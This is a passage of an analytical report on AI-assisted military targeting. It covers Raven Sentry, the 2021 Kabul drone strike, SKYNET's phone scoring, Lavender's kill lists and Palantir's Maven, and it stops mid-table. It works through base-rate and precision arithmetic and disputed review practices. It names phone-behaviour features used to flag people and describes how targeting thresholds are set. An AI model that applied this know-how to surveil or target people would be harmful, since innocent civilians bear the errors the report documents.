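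The White House document neither bans signature strikes nor lists permitted signatures, and the government has redacted parts of the reinstated rules. The document reports no change in the criteria for whom American forces may lawfully target under the 2001 authorisation to fight al-Qaeda and its associates. It also describes strikes on drug-trafficking groups in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific since September 2025, but does not explain how forces establish who is on a boat. The only attacks it mentions in Yemen are on the Houthis, but *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of renewed drone strikes on al-Qaeda there, despite official denials.

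### Predicting attacks on places

Raven Sentry, a system that American and NATO intelligence staff built in Afghanistan, used pattern recognition to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres rather than to judge individuals. Spahr, who wrote the insider's account *Raven Sentry* (2024), was chief of staff of the NATO mission's intelligence directorate until July 2020, a few months before the system began full-time operation.

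The project began because troops were leaving and taking their informants, analysts and aircraft with them. The staff knew that attacks often followed old patterns. Some matched attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s in location, time of year and weapons. Afghan colleagues pointed out local warning signs that the Americans could not recognise.

The team used only unclassified data, partly because the civilian engineers had no security clearance and partly so that it could share the results with Afghan forces. It trained the system on three databases of past attacks. Analysts labelled activity from the several weeks before each attack at places such as known meeting points and infiltration routes. The finished system monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data, including satellite images, as well as news reports and social media, though the social media posts were often too imprecise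 to help.

The system looked for anomalies in areas one kilometre square, such as movement along an old insurgent route or residents behaving as though they expected an attack. It then adjusted the risk for general conditions, since attacks were more likely above about 4°C, in dry weather and when less than 30% of the moon was lit. It usually took several anomalies, often combined with conditions that favoured an attack, to push the risk above the threshold for a warning.

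In Spahr's example, the system predicted an attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July, with 41 deaths (95% confidence interval 27 to 55). It also marked the square with the unusual activity, but it did not identify an attacker. Unusual activity can also have an ordinary cause. A market may close early because the traders have heard a warning, but also because of a funeral or because they have sold everything.

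Analysts set the system to accept some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening. They treated its warnings as raw reports and compared them with other intelligence, such as classified images and intercepted signals, before relying on them. Newly arrived staff needed training not to trust the output blindly, a tendency known as automation bias, which Spahr warned about.

By October 2020 analysts put Raven Sentry's accuracy at about 70%. In tests it had picked up more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, in most cases more than 48 hours ahead. Spahr doesn't define accuracy or give the number of false alarms, and a long prediction window can make success easier. If insurgents attacked one centre at random three times every 30 days, the chance of at least one attack in any 12-day window would be:

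1 − e^(−3 × 12 ÷ 30) ≈ 70%

A program that issued a warning for every window would then also be right 70% of the time. With one attack every 30 days, it would be right only 33% of the time. These examples show why Raven Sentry's accuracy needs to be compared with that of a simple forecast based on how often insurgents had attacked each centre before. Because both attack rates are invented, they don't show that Raven Sentry was no better than guessing.

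The experiment ran until the war ended in August 2021, and its warnings helped operators decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft. A prediction about a place can therefore affect how a drone crew judges whoever turns up there, if the crew arrives expecting an attack.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Something similar happened with the U.S. drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, though there is no sign that Raven Sentry was involved. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 Afghans at the airport. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie said the team received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, and some of them conflicted. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Another lead pointed to a compound that Islamic State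 planners were supposedly using, so the military watched it with up to six Reaper drones.

A white Corolla arrived at 08:52, driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer at the American aid group Nutrition and Education International. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) used released pages of an internal investigation to show how analysts interpreted what they saw. An earlier New York Times investigation, republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, used security-camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives to establish what he was doing.

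| Time | Observed act | Hostile reading | Actual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Car stops at the watched compound and a man hands over a bag | Contact with Islamic State | Ahmadi collected a laptop from his boss's home |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs | Fitted a report of a cell leader dropping off supplies | The men were at the aid group's office |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men carefully load the boot | Explosives | They were loading water, because deliveries to Ahmadi's neighbourhood had stopped |
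| During the day | Car makes several stops | "Erratic route" to avoid cameras | Ahmadi drove colleagues to and from work and on an errand |
| 16:51 | A man approaches the car in a walled courtyard | A co-conspirator at a staging post | Ahmadi's cousin greeted him at home |
| After 16:53 | A large fireball follows the missile strike | Explosives in the car | A propane tank had probably ignited |

The strike team fired at 16:53, under self-defence rules that required reasonable certainty. One witness told investigators that new intelligence by then indicated the airport attack had been postponed until the next day, but the team feared losing the car. Ahmadi's relatives said several children had come out to meet him and climbed in. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The *Presidential Policy Memorandum*, which Biden's White House issued later, still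 allowed agencies to act in self-defence against an imminent attack, so its tighter rules might not have applied to a strike like this one.

Human analysts did most of this pattern recognition. They watched the video and interpreted each new act in light of the intelligence they remembered. McKenzie said the team selected the car because of its movement at a known area of interest. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that the assessment came mainly from "interpretation of intelligence and observed movement" over eight hours. The summary mentions no program that scored the car or flagged its route.

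Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people for that review, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. He found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution as well as the confirmation bias and poor communication. He recommended procedures to reduce the bias. According to Janes, he saw no reason to doubt the intelligence itself. He thought the mistake was connecting it to that particular house and car.

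That explanation is plausible. The next day, Islamic State fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound, so there may well have been a real attacker in a similar car. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla was the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, so even a correct description of the attacker's car would have fit thousands of others and done little to identify it.

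McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that the team had no time to develop a pattern of life. The analysts tracked Ahmadi for eight hours on a single day and had no other days for comparison. They called his route erratic without knowing his usual one. A week of recordings might have shown him driving his colleagues to work every morning. Even a longer history could have misled them about the water, since deliveries stopped only after the Afghan government collapsed that month.

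The team also lacked information unrelated to movement, such as the fact that one of the stops was the office of an American aid group. They could have learned this by searching an up-to-date list of such offices, without any behavioural software. Just Security also supported Said's proposal for red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the team's interpretation. That person could have asked at 14:00 whether the heavy plastic containers held water, since the city had water shortages.

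### Activity and intent

A drone's video can establish that a man put containers in a car, but any intent to blow up an airport has to be inferred. Better cameras would mostly have given the team a sharper picture of the containers. Loading them is evidence of such intent only to the extent that attackers load containers more often than other people do.

The ratio between these two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose analysts treat each of five acts as three times as likely from an attacker as from a commuter. If the acts are independent, they multiply the odds that the driver is an attacker by 3⁵, or 243. If each act is really 1.2 times as likely from an attacker, they multiply the odds by about 2.5. Longer surveillance can therefore make a team much more confident without giving it much better evidence. In Kabul the acts were not independent either, because a man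 who drives his colleagues to work in the morning is likely to take them home in the afternoon.

Evidence can also count in the driver's favour. The released investigation noted that Ahmadi's car had stopped at a Taliban checkpoint. The Taliban and Islamic State were enemies, so a bomber with explosives in the boot would have had good reason to avoid one. A team or program that raises its threat estimate for suspicious acts but never lowers it for innocent ones will eventually flag almost any driver as suspicious.

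Inferring hostile intent takes far fewer steps when the activity is itself an attack. If a crew sees men set up a mortar and fire it at a base, they can be fairly sure of the men's intent without knowing their names or their usual routes. Driving, meeting people and carrying bags are weaker evidence of hostile intent, because ordinary people do them every day.

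## Scoring people from phone and contact data

Telephone networks record the calls and rough movements of nearly everyone who carries a phone, for months or years, so software can score a whole population, while a drone crew can watch only a few people at a time. The clues are much the same as in Kabul: journeys, meetings and changes of habit, most of them innocent. Outsiders know two such systems in some detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tested SKYNET on Pakistani phone records in 2012, and Israel has used Lavender in Gaza.

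### Turning a phone record into a score

The usual method is supervised learning, which is also used to train detectors to recognise trucks in pictures, but here the input is a row of numbers about a phone. Engineers choose features they can calculate for every phone, such as how many cell towers it used in a month, how many calls it made and how often its SIM card moved to another handset. They also need labels, meaning a list of phones that belong to known members of the group, and a sample of other phones for comparison. A training program finds combinations of features that separate the known members from the rest. The resulting model then scores every phone in the country, and somebody sets the threshold for flagging a phone.

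SKYNET used a random forest, a program made of many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone used more than 40 towers last month and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The training program builds each tree from a different random part of the data and picks the questions that best separate phones labelled as belonging to known members from the others. If 430 of 500 trees group a phone with the labelled ones, its score is 0.86. The score measures how closely the phone resembles the labelled ones, not the chance that its owner is a member.

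### SKYNET's search for couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains slides from June 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden, that describe a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA had used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden.

The analysts started with seven known courier "selectors", each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. They wanted to find similar phone use among about 55 million selectors that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They calculated 80 features of how each phone moved and was used to communicate, but deliberately ignored whether it had been in contact with a known suspect. Couriers, for example, used more cell towers than typical Pakistanis because they travelled more.

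A second NSA presentation, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviours that interested the agency. They include return trips from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad, overnight stays, visits to airports, receiving calls without making any, switching the phone off often, and "excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets. The call records came from major Pakistani telephone companies.

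To test a program, the analysts trained it on six of the seven selectors and checked how highly it scored the seventh compared with random Pakistani selectors, all of which they assumed were innocent. They repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. The table gives the results at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. "Tasked" phones were ones the NSA had already selected for surveillance.

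| Method | False positive rate | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Distance from the average courier, outgoing features | 43% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus extra labels | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

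To get the extra labels, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from the reports that contained it, and kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

They then ran the programs on all 55 million selectors. The top 500 included 21 tasked phones, when chance would have produced fewer than one, and this led them to believe they were "on the right track". This result is good evidence that the program could find phones like those already of interest to the NSA, but weaker evidence that it found couriers. The visible part of the list included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones were not yet under surveillance, so the agency could not check them in the same way.

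In the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden several times. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and also says he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the presentation gives no evidence that he did. He already had a number on an American terrorism watch list, so he was probably under suspicion before SKYNET scored him. The presentation doesn't show which features raised his score, but a journalist who covers militants may well travel to the same cities as their couriers and take similar care with his phone.

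Neither presentation shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. The courier slides describe an experiment with preliminary results, and in the second presentation analysts review travel reports and decide which to pursue. Zaidan was still working as bureau chief in May 2015, almost three years after the slide. The NSA declined to explain how it used the results. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people said, but he was not describing SKYNET. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is much more likely that such programs were one source of intelligence among several. It also points out that membership of a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target, so even a correct SKYNET result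 would not have established that a strike was lawful.

### Precision among 55 million phones

A false positive rate of 0.008% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged phone belongs to a courier:

P(courier, given flagged) = P(flagged, given courier) × P(courier) ÷ P(flagged)

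The first term on the right is the recall and the second is the base rate. The last term is the probability that the program flags a phone, which is the sum of two probabilities. The program correctly flags a courier's phone with probability recall × base rate, and wrongly flags someone else's with probability false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Dividing by this sum gives the formula for precision used earlier for the 10,000 vehicles.

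Nobody has published the true number of couriers, so suppose there were 100 among the 55 million phones. At the threshold in the slides, the program would find 50 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.18%, it would also flag about 99,000 other phones:

50 ÷ (50 + 99,000) ≈ 0.05%

With the lower rate of 0.008%, it would flag about 4,400 other phones:

50 ÷ (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1%

Even with the better program, about 89 of every 90 flagged phones would belong to someone else. In the next table, recall stays at 50% and the base rate varies.

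| True couriers | Precision, 0.18% false positive rate | Precision, 0.008% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 55 million | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 in 55 million | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 in 55 million | 4.8% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 98% |

A phone flagged by the better program is more likely than not to be a courier's only if more than one in about 6,250 phones belongs to a courier. That would mean around 8,800 couriers in Pakistan, far more than a few leaders in hiding could use.

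A precision of 1.1% can still be useful. An analyst would need to examine about 90 phones from the flagged list to find one courier, compared with 550,000 phones picked at random. If the next step is to look at more records, a wrong flag wastes some of the analyst's time and intrudes somewhat on the privacy of the phone's owner. It would be indefensible to launch a missile strike based on the same flag alone.

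Such a program can be much more precise when other intelligence has already narrowed the search, but how much more depends on the false positive rate in the narrower group. Suppose informants connect 2,000 phones with a militant network and 20 of them belong to couriers. At a false positive rate of 0.18%, the program would flag 10 couriers and about four other people. But the NSA measured that rate on random Pakistanis, most of whom live very differently from couriers. People around a militant network are more likely to travel the same roads as couriers and to change phones. If the rate in this group were 10%, the program would flag 10 couriers and 198 other people, and precision would drop to about 5%.

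The early trials described in the slides show signs of this problem. The simple method based on the average courier had an error rate of 10–20% at the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common. But it did "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest allies.

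### Error rates from seven couriers

The calculations above assume the NSA's error rates are accurate, but seven selectors are too few to establish them. With seven examples, recall can only change in steps of one seventh, or about 14 percentage points, so no threshold finds exactly half. If the program found four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall would run from about 18% to 90%. That interval also assumes the seven were a random sample of all couriers, but they were only the ones the NSA knew about, and a courier who never carried a phone could not be among them.

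The false positive rate is less reliable than a sample of 100,000 random phones would suggest, because the couriers' scores determined the threshold. The analysts in effect lowered the threshold until half of the couriers scored above it, then counted the random phones that also did, which was about 180 for the first random forest and eight for the second. The threshold therefore depended on the score of one or two couriers in the middle of the ranking. With seven different couriers, it could have been much lower, and thousands of innocent phones could have scored above it.

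The slides also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a courier ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The extra labels cut the false positive rate by a factor of 22 but worsened this average from 1/9.9 to 1/14. A single courier could account for the whole change. If one courier had ranked second, another fifth and the other five far down the list, the average would be about (1/2 + 1/5) ÷ 7, or 1/10. If the courier in fifth place then dropped far down too, the average would be about 1/14.

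Several other features of the test could have inflated the results. The slides count selectors, not people, so if one courier used two SIM cards, the program might have trained on one and then detected the other in the test. The slides also mention 100,000 random selectors in both training and testing, without specifying whether they were the same ones. If so, the program had already been trained to classify them as innocent. The analysts also compared several methods on the same seven couriers, so the best result was partly due to luck.

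The extra labels did not make up for the shortage of known couriers. A report about couriers may include the number of someone's brother, landlord or mechanic. Keeping only numbers with interesting travel patterns is also circular, because it selects phones for the behaviour the program is supposed to discover. A program trained on such labels may learn the analysts' idea of a courier. If analysts then chose phones to monitor on the same basis, they would seem to confirm that idea.

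### Lavender's 37,000 names

Lavender became widely known in April 2024, when the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported the accounts of anonymous intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants, and marked 37,000 people as suspects. According to the original investigation, archived by the AI Incident Database, staff arrived at the reported accuracy of 90% by checking a random sample of several hundred names.

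This kind of check measures precision. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. A sample of 300 with 30 errors would put the true error rate between about 7% and 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 people. That estimate is much more reliable than any based on seven couriers, as long as the checkers knew the right answers.

Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants before the war, so 3,700 wrong names would imply a false positive rate of about 0.17%. SKYNET's first random forest had almost the same rate, 0.18%, but its precision was 0.05% in the example with 100 couriers. The difference in precision comes almost entirely from the base rate, because Israel was looking for tens of thousands of militants in a small territory, while the NSA was looking for a handful of couriers in a large country.

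Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers have a list of known members but no list of people known to be innocent. Everyone else is unlabelled, including members nobody has identified.

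A program trained this way first learns who resembles the people on the list. To estimate who is a member, engineers can apply a standard correction:

chance of being a member = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all members who are on the list

Suppose 10% of the people with a certain phone pattern are on the list of known members. Someone with that pattern has a 50% chance of being a member if the list covers a fifth of all members, but a 25% chance if it covers two fifths. The engineers have to estimate the share of members on the list because they cannot count the ones they haven't found. The correction also assumes that the known members are typical of all members, which is unlikely if intelligence staff mostly find the ones who are careless with their phones.

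The labels may have been wrong as well as incomplete. Fortune reports that the training data included civil defence workers, who rescue people and put out fires. They worked for Gaza's Hamas-run government, so they may have shared many contacts with Hamas fighters. A program that learns from their records will give high scores to other rescuers. If the people checking the sample also counted civil defence workers as Hamas, they would have marked those names as correct, and the 90% would overstate how many people on the list were fighters.

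War can also change what a feature indicates. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender. The machine's signs of suspicion included sharing a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. If Lavender used changes of address and kept updating its scores, the evacuation would have made ordinary families look more suspicious.

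### Twenty seconds or a full review

The reporting is most disputed on what happened after Lavender marked someone. An officer identified as B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. In the fuller account that Common Dreams reprinted, B. said that staff checked the machine's work at first, but later only made sure that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, before considering collateral damage. Such a check would remove women listed by mistake but not a man listed by mistake, such as a paramedic.

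The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the only basis for identifying him as a target. A trained analyst must make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The same procedure applies to Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings and other objects as targets. The IDF maintains that the tools make analysts' work more precise.

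Calling Lavender a database does not rule out scoring, since a database can store a score next to each name. The label also fits poorly with a tool "for finding new terrorists", if that tool was Lavender. The IDF's account is more persuasive on procedure, but it describes what the rules require and gives no figures for how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected. B.'s account describes practice, but it comes from one anonymous officer, who may not have seen how other units worked.

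Later work puts more of the responsibility on commanders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing reporting from 2024, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. A Washington Post report republished by the NZ Herald quotes an intelligence official saying that an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems. In Ynetnews' account of the same report, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment think tank says the military appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties. +972 Magazine itself later reported that officials had "significantly lowered the criteria" for deciding which targets could be killed at home, and that experts blamed human decisions for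 the scale of the killing.

These explanations are compatible. If commanders decide that a high score and a male voice are enough, a review can take 20 seconds or less, and the officer who signs off is following the rules. The sign-off then does little to catch a wrong name, however many people take part. Records of how many names reviewers rejected, and why, would do more to settle the dispute than another description of the procedure. A later section covers experiments on how well people check a machine's advice.

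### Where to set the bar

Human Rights Watch reports that Israeli officers set the score above which the military could mark a person as a target. According to the archived +972 investigation, the number of names changed repeatedly as officers changed the threshold for classifying someone as a Hamas operative. An invented population of 2 million, including 30,000 members of an armed group, illustrates the effect of such a change.

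| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12,000 | 394 | 97% |
| Middle | 21,000 | 2,364 | 90% |
| Loose | 27,000 | 19,700 | 58% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one doubles the length of the list, adding 6,000 members and more than 17,000 people who are not members. Only 26% of the added names are correct, much worse than the average for the whole list. If someone tests the system at the middle threshold and then lowers it, the 90% no longer applies.

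A demand for more targets has the same effect, even if nobody announces a new threshold. If commanders want 100 names a day and staff have used up the highest scores, the next 100 must come from further down the list. The base rate also falls among those who remain as members die or leave, so a threshold that once gave 90% precision gives less.

Officers can also lengthen the list by widening the definition of a member. If the definition expands from fighters to anyone on the Hamas government's payroll, police officers and clerks count as correct identifications. The reported accuracy can then stay at 90% or rise while the share of civilians on the list grows. To interpret an accuracy figure, readers therefore need to know the threshold and definition used to measure it.

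### Whose phone is it?

According to Human Rights Watch, Israel locates marked people with a tool known as "Where's Daddy?", which tracks their phones and alerts operators when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool that did this, but did not confirm the tool's other technical details.

Locating a phone from cell towers is imprecise, and damaged towers and power cuts in Gaza made it less accurate still. Gilgamesh, the drone-borne device, could track a phone to within 30 feet, according to Gregory, but greater precision doesn't help if someone else has the phone. Human Rights Watch notes that people in war zones often change numbers or devices in an emergency. A family may also share the one phone that still has power.

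This error adds to the errors in the list. Suppose 90% of the names are correct and the right person is carrying the phone 85% of the time (an invented figure). If the two are independent:

0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 77%

Out of 100 attacks, about 10 would target people who should never have been on the list, and another 13 or 14 would target a real member's phone while someone else had it.

The two errors are probably not independent. Militants who know that phones draw strikes have good reason to leave them at home, pass them on or swap SIM cards, so the phones of real members may be the least reliable guide to where their owners are. The NSA's slides and Sariel's book both list swapping among suspicious habits, so it raises a person's score while making it less certain that the phone will lead to that person.

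Shared or resold phones can also make the scores wrong. If a militant sells his handset, the software may attribute months of his suspicious contacts to the buyer unless it detects the change of owner. In its second presentation, the NSA told analysts to look for handset sharing, so the agency knew about the problem. Comparing the voice on a call with earlier recordings could also reveal a new user, but checking only that the voice is male would not distinguish a militant from his brother.

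## From a flagged target to a recommended strike

After software gives a phone a high score or draws a box around a truck, staff still have to decide whether to accept it as a target, find an aircraft that can reach it and choose a weapon. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, as saying that before such software his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. The Maven Smart System puts all of these steps on one screen.

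### From a dot on the map to an order

Stanley demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. The user starts with a map that combines data feeds such as satellite images, drone video and a flight tracker, and can switch each feed on or off. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson compared the map to "Google Earth for war", with white dots that carry coordinates, an elevation and a label for friend or foe. Detection models add their results and, in live video, put a yellow box around each possible target. According to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a press report on the demonstration, Stanley narrowed the list of potential targets to one car in a car park.

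A person then validates the detection, mainly by confirming that the software has labelled the object correctly. In Air Force doctrine's terms, this establishes the type of vehicle but not its allegiance or intent.

Nomination turns the detection into a proposed target. Stanley did this with a "left click, right click, left click", as Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes him. The target then moves to a screen for generating courses of action, or possible ways of attacking it. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the surveillance feeds to assess the result.

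The three clicks don't show how long staff would need to establish that a real car was hostile. CSIS's account of the public demonstrations also leaves out the lawyer and the no-strike list. That work may happen in another part of the software or outside it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists estimating collateral damage among the targeting tasks that AI tools on the platform can assist with or perform.

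Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that users can automate parts of Palantir's platform to the point where a person only has to approve a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

### Ranking three aircraft

Suppose the pickup that left the compound is now parked at a farm and three aircraft could attack it. In this invented example, the program gives 10 points to the best value in each column, 0 to the worst and a proportional number to the value in between. It then combines the points, weighting time at 50%, fuel at 30% and distance at 20%.

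| | Time to strike | Fuel left to stay overhead | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby drone | 6 min | 60 min | 36 km | 6.5 |
| Jet | 4 min | 30 min | 60 km | 5.7 |
| Distant drone | 12 min | 150 min | 72 km | 3.0 |

The nearby drone's score is:

0.5 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.5

It ranks first although the jet would arrive two minutes sooner. If the commander expects a long wait for the driver to come out, fuel matters more. Weighting fuel at 70%, time at 20% and distance at 10% moves the distant drone from last place to first, with a score of 7.0. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences what the software recommends.

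No column describes the driver, so if the tracker swapped the two pickups under the bridge and this one belongs to the farmer, the nearby drone is still 36 km away and still scores 6.5. Multiplying every score by the probability that the target is valid wouldn't change the order either, and the nearby drone would still come first. At a probability of 90% the scores become 5.9, 5.1 and 2.7, and at 15% they become 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

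The probability that the pickup is a valid target would matter if the list also included the option of not attacking. Suppose "keep watching" has a fixed score of 4. The nearby drone beats it only if that probability exceeds 4 ÷ 6.5, or about 62%. CSIS's description of the demonstrations mentions no such option, so the user has to supply it. The user also has to catch errors in stored records. RUSI thinks faulty historical data probably led to the strike on a school in Minab, which a later section covers, and comparing aircraft would not have exposed that mistake.

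### What language models add

Detection models find objects in pictures. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, lets staff ask about the results in ordinary words. An analyst could ask which vehicles had stopped at both the compound and the farm that week, and the model would search the records and write an answer. The analyst would not have to build the search by hand, but if the tracker had swapped two vehicles' identities, the answer would contain the same error.

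The strength of the evidence varies by use. Palantir publicly demonstrated the question-and-answer function in 2023. An analyst asked about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action and moved parts of the plan forward from the same window. The demonstration used a fictional scenario and showed planned features. In March 2026, the company described examples in which its software loaded detections from outside programs and drone sensors, then answered questions about them or recommended next steps.

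CSIS bases its account of summaries on unpublished Palantir documents, which describe a tool for analysing documents that users upload. According to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. A person reading nonstop at 300 pages an hour would need more than two years to read one day's text, so people can check no more than a sample of the results against the originals.

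Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at NGA, the geospatial intelligence agency, says that language models find patterns across thousands of detections, interpret an enemy's intent and help develop courses of action. His account includes no test of how often the patterns were real. CSIS infers from officials' general remarks about AI and coding that language models may also write some of Maven's code.

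In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of software agents that will search intelligence and operational systems continuously rather than only when asked. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* presents the project, which Stanley's office leads, as part of a wider AI strategy. In CDO Magazine, Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A commander does make the decision when choosing among the agents' options, but the agents have already selected which of thousands of observations to turn into options, and the commander may never see the rest.

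The language model in Maven has been Anthropic's Claude. The American command for the Middle East used Claude in the war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires defence suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that the company's products would probably work with other language models in the future. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed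 to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would be available in Maven.

### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. That status gives a programme formal approval and its own place in the budget. Every regional command already used the system. In his memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Feinberg promised "stable funding and resourcing". DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described the timetable as ambitious. Harper mentioned the deadline eight days before it expired but did not report that the Pentagon had met it.

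The memo also moved oversight of the system to Stanley's office, which had previously shared Maven with NGA. The two parts of Maven are easy to confuse because NGA's part, which included the detection models, had become a programme of record in 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

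From 1 October, a new licence opened the system to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. Previously, only certain commands had access. According to NATO (2026), the alliance's own version reached full technical capability on 22 June. The US Army was trying to train people fast enough, and its *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes plans for a standard eight-hour course for the soldiers who operate it.

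### Gospel, Delta and ASGARD

Other countries' systems recommend different things. Israel's Gospel proposes what to attack, mainly buildings and other objects, so its errors are about whether a house has a military use. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield platform, mostly shows people where to look. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that detection software in Delta's Vezha module analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month for Russian equipment. Britain's ASGARD, which the British Army tested in Estonia in 2025, links sensors with weapons and helps commanders pair them, much like the later steps in Maven.

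A wrong recommendation from Gospel might lead a commander to strike a family home, whereas one from ASGARD might lead to the use of a poor weapon against a real tank. A commander who gets faster recommendations from Gospel therefore has more to check than one who only gets a faster choice of weapon.

### Detected, recommended, approved or struck

Reports on Maven's speed often use "targets" for objects at different stages: detected by software, recommended for attack by software or staff, approved for attack by a commander, or struck by a weapon. The best-known figures cover only some of these stages.

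| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
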